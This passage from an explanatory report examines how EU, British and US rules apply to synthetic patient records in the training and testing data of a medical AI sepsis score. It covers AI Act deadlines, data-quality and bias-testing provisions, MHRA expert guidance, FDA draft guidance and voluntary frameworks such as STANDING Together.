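In the EU, the score is a medical device because doctors would use it to decide on treatment, so the Medical Devices Regulation already applies to its supplier. For software like this, the regulation normally requires an independent organization authorized to assess products, called a notified body, to examine the evidence that the device is safe and works. The regulation has no specific rules on training data.

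The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does have such rules. They apply to high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an outside assessment, wherever the supplier is based. But the EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

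| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, including new conditions for using sensitive data in bias tests |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to mark AI-generated content, for new generators |
| 2 December 2026 | The same duty, for generators on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
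| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The sepsis score would have to comply from August 2028, a year later than first planned. If the supplier also sold it for emergency triage, it would fall into both high-risk categories. Under the amended Act, such a product follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the Act does not specify which category's compliance date applies, so the supplier should plan for the earlier one.

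If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a device before the new rules apply to it, for example in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, so a company that sells to public hospitals should not rely on this exemption.

### Data quality and representativeness

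Article 10 of the AI Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose, according to the wording quoted in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives a stricter version, in which datasets must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors".

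These rules cover synthetic records because the Act defines data by their use, not their origin. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, training data are data "used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters".

But the wording fits synthetic records badly. An entry in a real record is an error if it differs from what happened to the patient. A synthetic record describes no real patient, so only impossible values, contradictions and wrong proportions can count as errors.

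Representativeness is harder to judge. Article 10 allows a supplier to meet this requirement with a combination of datasets, and adding the 2,000 synthetic women raises the share of pregnant patients from 0.5% to 6.7%. That share might match the one in the hospitals where the score will be used, but nearly all the pregnant women in the data would be synthetic. The Act doesn't specify whether synthetic patients can represent real ones, or how many real patients a group needs. European standards could settle both points.

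The supplier must also document where its data came from and how it selected and cleaned them. If nobody records this when the language model generates the data, the supplier can't reconstruct it in 2028, so a provenance record is worth keeping now, before the law requires one.

Information about the language model itself may be hard to get. The Act requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and any company whose AI model or tools are "used or integrated" in it. A language model that only wrote training records is not part of the finished system, so it is doubtful whether this requirement applies.

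The assessor may also lack relevant experience. The Omnibus introduced codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. The sepsis score would probably come under "AI systems that process structured data", whether its training records came from hospitals or from a language model.

Notified bodies check compliance before sale, and national authorities supervise products afterwards. A large company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

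### Synthetic data in bias tests

The Act mentions synthetic data in its rules on bias testing. The supplier needs data on health and ethnic origin to find out whether the score misses sepsis more often in pregnant women or in some ethnic groups, and European data protection law treats such data as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a allows suppliers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if they cannot do so effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The supplier must record why it needed the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

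A supplier can use synthetic patients for some bias checks, such as whether the score changes when only the recorded sex changes. But it cannot use them to measure how often the score misses sepsis in real pregnant women. If the language model that wrote the training records also generates the test patients, both will probably contain the same mistakes. The test patients may also lack the differences between groups that a bias test needs, as Keough's simulated patients did.

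The supplier should therefore have little trouble justifying the use of real data, since Article 4a requires considering whether synthetic data would be effective, not merely whether they exist. The permission is already in force, but the duty to look for bias does not apply to this device until 2028. Hospitals that use high-risk systems can also rely on Article 4a, but it does not require them to test anything.

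### Whether tables need a mark

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The requirement covers "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" and does not mention tables.

A discharge letter written by a chatbot is clearly text. A table that the chatbot writes out value by value is arguably text too, because the model produces it as a string of characters. It would be a stretch to call a table text if it came from a CTGAN or from running a program that the language model wrote. The law could therefore apply differently to two files that look identical.

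Even where the duty applies, it falls on the company that provides the generator, not the supplier that uses it. Generators developed and used only for scientific research are exempt. The section on disclosure recommended a flag on every row, but this therefore remains voluntary for the supplier's training table.

### The dispute over device law

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would have exempted medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Parliament (2025) summarizes the revision as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, decided against the exemption when they agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026.

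The question remains open, however. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited because product law already gives equal protection. Device law is also still being revised, and Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

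*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the campaign group Health Action International, objects that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations. Protection would depend on later acts and standards whose timing and scope are not guaranteed. The trade association MedTech Europe sees the revision of device law as the next chance to address manufacturers' concerns about parallel requirements.

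Although a single set of rules would save suppliers work, Health Action International's concern is well founded for synthetic data, because device law has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 10. If devices left the Act before replacement rules were ready, no specific EU product rule would cover the data on the 2,000 invented women.

### The European Health Data Space

The supplier would need fewer synthetic patients if it could get more real records. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, is meant to make real records easier to get. Companies and researchers will be able to apply to a national health data access body for permission to use patient records, including for training and testing AI. Most of these provisions apply from 26 March 2029, almost eight months after the AI Act's data rules start to apply to medical devices. The supplier will therefore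 have to show that its data are representative before it can request real records this way.

Users will work with the records in a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data. A company could train a generator there and ask to export the synthetic table, but approval would depend on whether the table still counts as personal data, which has to be judged for each dataset.

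Jiang, Domingues and Mendes (2025), in *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, point out that synthetic data have no legal definition. They want risk-based rules and standard quality measures. Their conclusions cover only medical images, but the lack of a definition causes the same difficulty for tabular data.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 bind the supplier, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. The most useful document on synthetic data is *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025). The MHRA and the PHG Foundation convened the experts behind it, but it is not official guidance.

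Its scope fits the sepsis score well because it covers tables used to train, tune or test models that predict risk or support clinical decisions, but not free text or images. Under it, manufacturers should show that synthetic data are faithful to real data and represent the intended patients, and explain how they made the data. Evidence for a regulator should rarely be purely synthetic, and should generally rely less on synthetic data the riskier the device is.

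Manufacturers also state how much they rely on synthetic data:

| Level | Role of the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| 1 | Supplementing a large real dataset |
| 2 | Filling gaps, together with expert knowledge or models of disease processes |
| 3 | Generating more data where real data are limited |
| 4 | Serving as the main evidence, without further real data or expert adjustment |

The supplier could honestly choose level 1, since 94% of its records are real, but level 3 better describes the evidence for pregnant women. The experts ask about the evidence as a whole, and a manufacturer could avoid this ambiguity by giving a separate level for each patient group.

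Some of the questions assume that the generator learned from a source dataset. The supplier can describe its 150 women, but it cannot find out whether the language model's training text fairly represented sepsis in pregnancy.

Two suggestions in the document warrant caution. One is that a highly explainable model may need less clinical validation, but an explainable model can still be wrong, like the linear regression trained on Claude's hip-fracture data. The other is that regulators may accept synthetic test data if the manufacturer justifies their use, although real data remain the gold standard. That use should be hard to justify after the misleading scores on synthetic data in Mitra and colleagues' study.

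Reich and colleagues also put fidelity ahead of privacy measures such as suppressing small groups or adding noise. They would instead protect patients by restricting access to the synthetic data. This is sensible for a medical device, because suppression removes the unusual patients for whom the device is most likely to be wrong. But a table made this way may be unsafe to publish. In NHS guidance, Warren asks research teams to assess whether someone could identify a patient from synthetic data that replace a real dataset, and to add safeguards until the risk is sufficiently remote. A supplier can follow both documents if the table stays in a controlled environment.

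Once the score is on sale, British law requires the supplier to monitor it. The experts suggest collecting real-world performance data over the five years before recertification, and say regulators may accept some gaps in the evidence if later data will fill them. This could be the most valuable step in the example, because if 2% of pregnant inpatients develop sepsis, the 150 real women include only about three cases, far too few for a useful test. Patients would bear the risk in the meantime, so the supplier should tell hospitals how little it knows about the score's accuracy in pregnancy.

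The 16 listed members of the expert group come from the MHRA, universities, companies, a standards body and the PHG Foundation. None is listed as a patient representative, although one of the questions is how much uncertainty patients should accept. The PHG Foundation's *Synthetic data in health-related research* calls the document a first step and the ideas preliminary.

The MHRA also runs a programme in which developers and the regulator try out the rules on real products. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven of these products between April 2025 and March 2026. It acknowledges that medical AI raises questions that existing frameworks "were not built to answer".

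### The United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have to authorize the score before sale, as it did with Sepsis ImmunoScore, another sepsis tool, in 2024. The supplier must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The device statute has no specific rule on synthetic training data.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that companies describe where their training and test data came from, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how the device performs in relevant subgroups. Test data should be independent of the data used for development. The draft also includes an example of a model card, a short summary for users of how a device works and what its limits are. Such guidance is not binding, but the FDA is likely to question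 a company that ignores it.

For this supplier, the Spanish records are as much of a problem as the synthetic ones. American patients differ from Spanish patients in ethnic background, other illnesses and the care they receive, and the 2,000 synthetic records of women would not correct for these differences. The supplier needs a test on real American patients, with enough pregnant women to give a meaningful result.

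The FDA's glossary of AI terms, quoted by Reich and colleagues, defines synthetic data as artificial data that generally mimic real patients' records but contain nothing real or specific about any individual. A generator that has memorized a patient's record can produce data that fail this definition, so the supplier should test for memorization before calling its data synthetic in a submission.

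The word "validation" can also cause confusion. Under the AI Act, validation data are used to evaluate a trained model and tune its settings. The FDA calls these tuning data and generally avoids "validation" in this sense because the word has another meaning in American device rules. A supplier that copies a European table of "validation results" into an American submission could appear to claim that it has confirmed the device's performance when it has only tuned the model.

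Another FDA draft from January 2025 applies if a drug company uses the score to support a claim about a medicine, for example by selecting patients for a trial. In the first three of its seven steps, the company defines the question, describes the model's role in answering it and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that generates a trial's entire control group would rank high on both, whereas a score that only flags patients for a doctor to examine would influence the decision less.

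Neither draft limits the share of synthetic records in training data. Neither gives a hospital the right to know that 93% of the pregnant women in the training data for a score were synthetic. A hospital that wants this information should ask for it in the purchase contract.

### Voluntary frameworks

Several international groups have published advice that the supplier could follow in all three markets. In January 2024, WHO first issued its guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with text, images and other kinds of data. STANDING Together, published in December 2024, contains 29 recommendations on diversity and transparency in health datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to it.

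In *Governing synthetic data in medical research* (2025), published in The Lancet Digital Health, Boraschi and colleagues at Cambridge call for agreed definitions of quality, safety and fairness, and for guidelines on appropriate use. A summary by Engineering Biology in Cambridge lists their main concerns as quality, privacy, equity, transparency and accountability.

| | WHO guidance | STANDING Together | Boraschi and colleagues |
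|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Design models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy those tasks need | Describe a dataset's limitations and known sources of error | Adopt standard measures of synthetic data quality |
| Disclosure | Publish independent audits after release | Document who is in the dataset, who is missing and how the data came about | Keep track of which data are real and which are synthetic |
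| Bias | Report results by characteristics such as age, race and disability | Identify groups at risk of harm and test performance in them | Check whether a model trained on synthetic data works better for some groups |
| Enforcement | None by WHO, though governments can adopt it | None, though regulators, funders and journals can require it | None, since it is a call for future rules |

STANDING Together would be the most useful of the three to the supplier today, because it concerns the dataset and the supplier already has the facts needed to follow it. The documentation would have to count real and synthetic patients separately, because a single total of 2,150 pregnant women would hide the problem the recommendations are meant to expose.

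Reich and colleagues mention STANDING Together alongside the Medical Devices Regulations as an example of a regulatory framework, which obscures an important difference in enforcement. The MHRA can act against a manufacturer that breaks the regulations, but ignoring STANDING Together carries a penalty only if a contract, funder or regulator has made compliance a condition.

The European white paper *Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (Yalic and colleagues, 2025), written by members of the healthcare task force of the association BDVA, promotes a larger role for synthetic data in European health research. It also reports unresolved legal questions and a lack of benchmarks, and recommends shared tests, clearer law and supervised environments for trying out new methods. Since supporters of the technology are also asking for clearer rules, legal uncertainty is probably holding back careful users as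 well as careless ones.

### Separate rules or existing ones

Reich and colleagues hold synthetic data to the same standards of good practice as other medical data, and the AI Act takes much the same approach. The case for this is strong, because a bad sepsis score does a patient the same harm whether its training records were invented or badly collected, and a proper test on real patients can detect both faults.

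Separate rules would also need to define synthetic data, and borderline cases are difficult. A real note rephrased by a language model is partly synthetic, and so is a future that Comet simulates for a real patient. If the label "synthetic" brought extra duties, some companies would call their records "augmented" instead.

Boraschi and colleagues, Yalic and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues want more specific rules or standards. The sepsis example supports them on several points. Existing law is written as if each record stands for a person, so it doesn't deal well with cases where a supplier fills a group with invented patients. It doesn't clearly require generated tables to be marked, and it sets no minimum number of real patients.

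Existing rules also apply mainly to products. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, so Article 10 would not cover a prediction model published in a journal but never used in clinical care. A teaching file or a public dataset, such as the stroke table on Kaggle, is not a medical device. Journals, ethics boards and data repositories have to oversee these, under rules that differ between institutions.

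Existing device law is probably sufficient when a supplier has tested its product on enough real patients from every relevant group. It works least well for groups with too few patients to test, where suppliers are also most tempted to generate synthetic ones. The best additions would therefore be narrow: separate counts of real and synthetic patients in each group, a label for synthetic data that stays in the file, and a test set of real patients. Regulators could put these into technical standards and official guidance without a new law. They would require little extra work, because a supplier that generated 2,000 synthetic records of women already knows how many real records it started with.

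A general certificate for synthetic datasets would be less useful, because the synthetic records of the 2,000 women could be good enough for checking that the hospital's software displays the score correctly but unfit for training that software.
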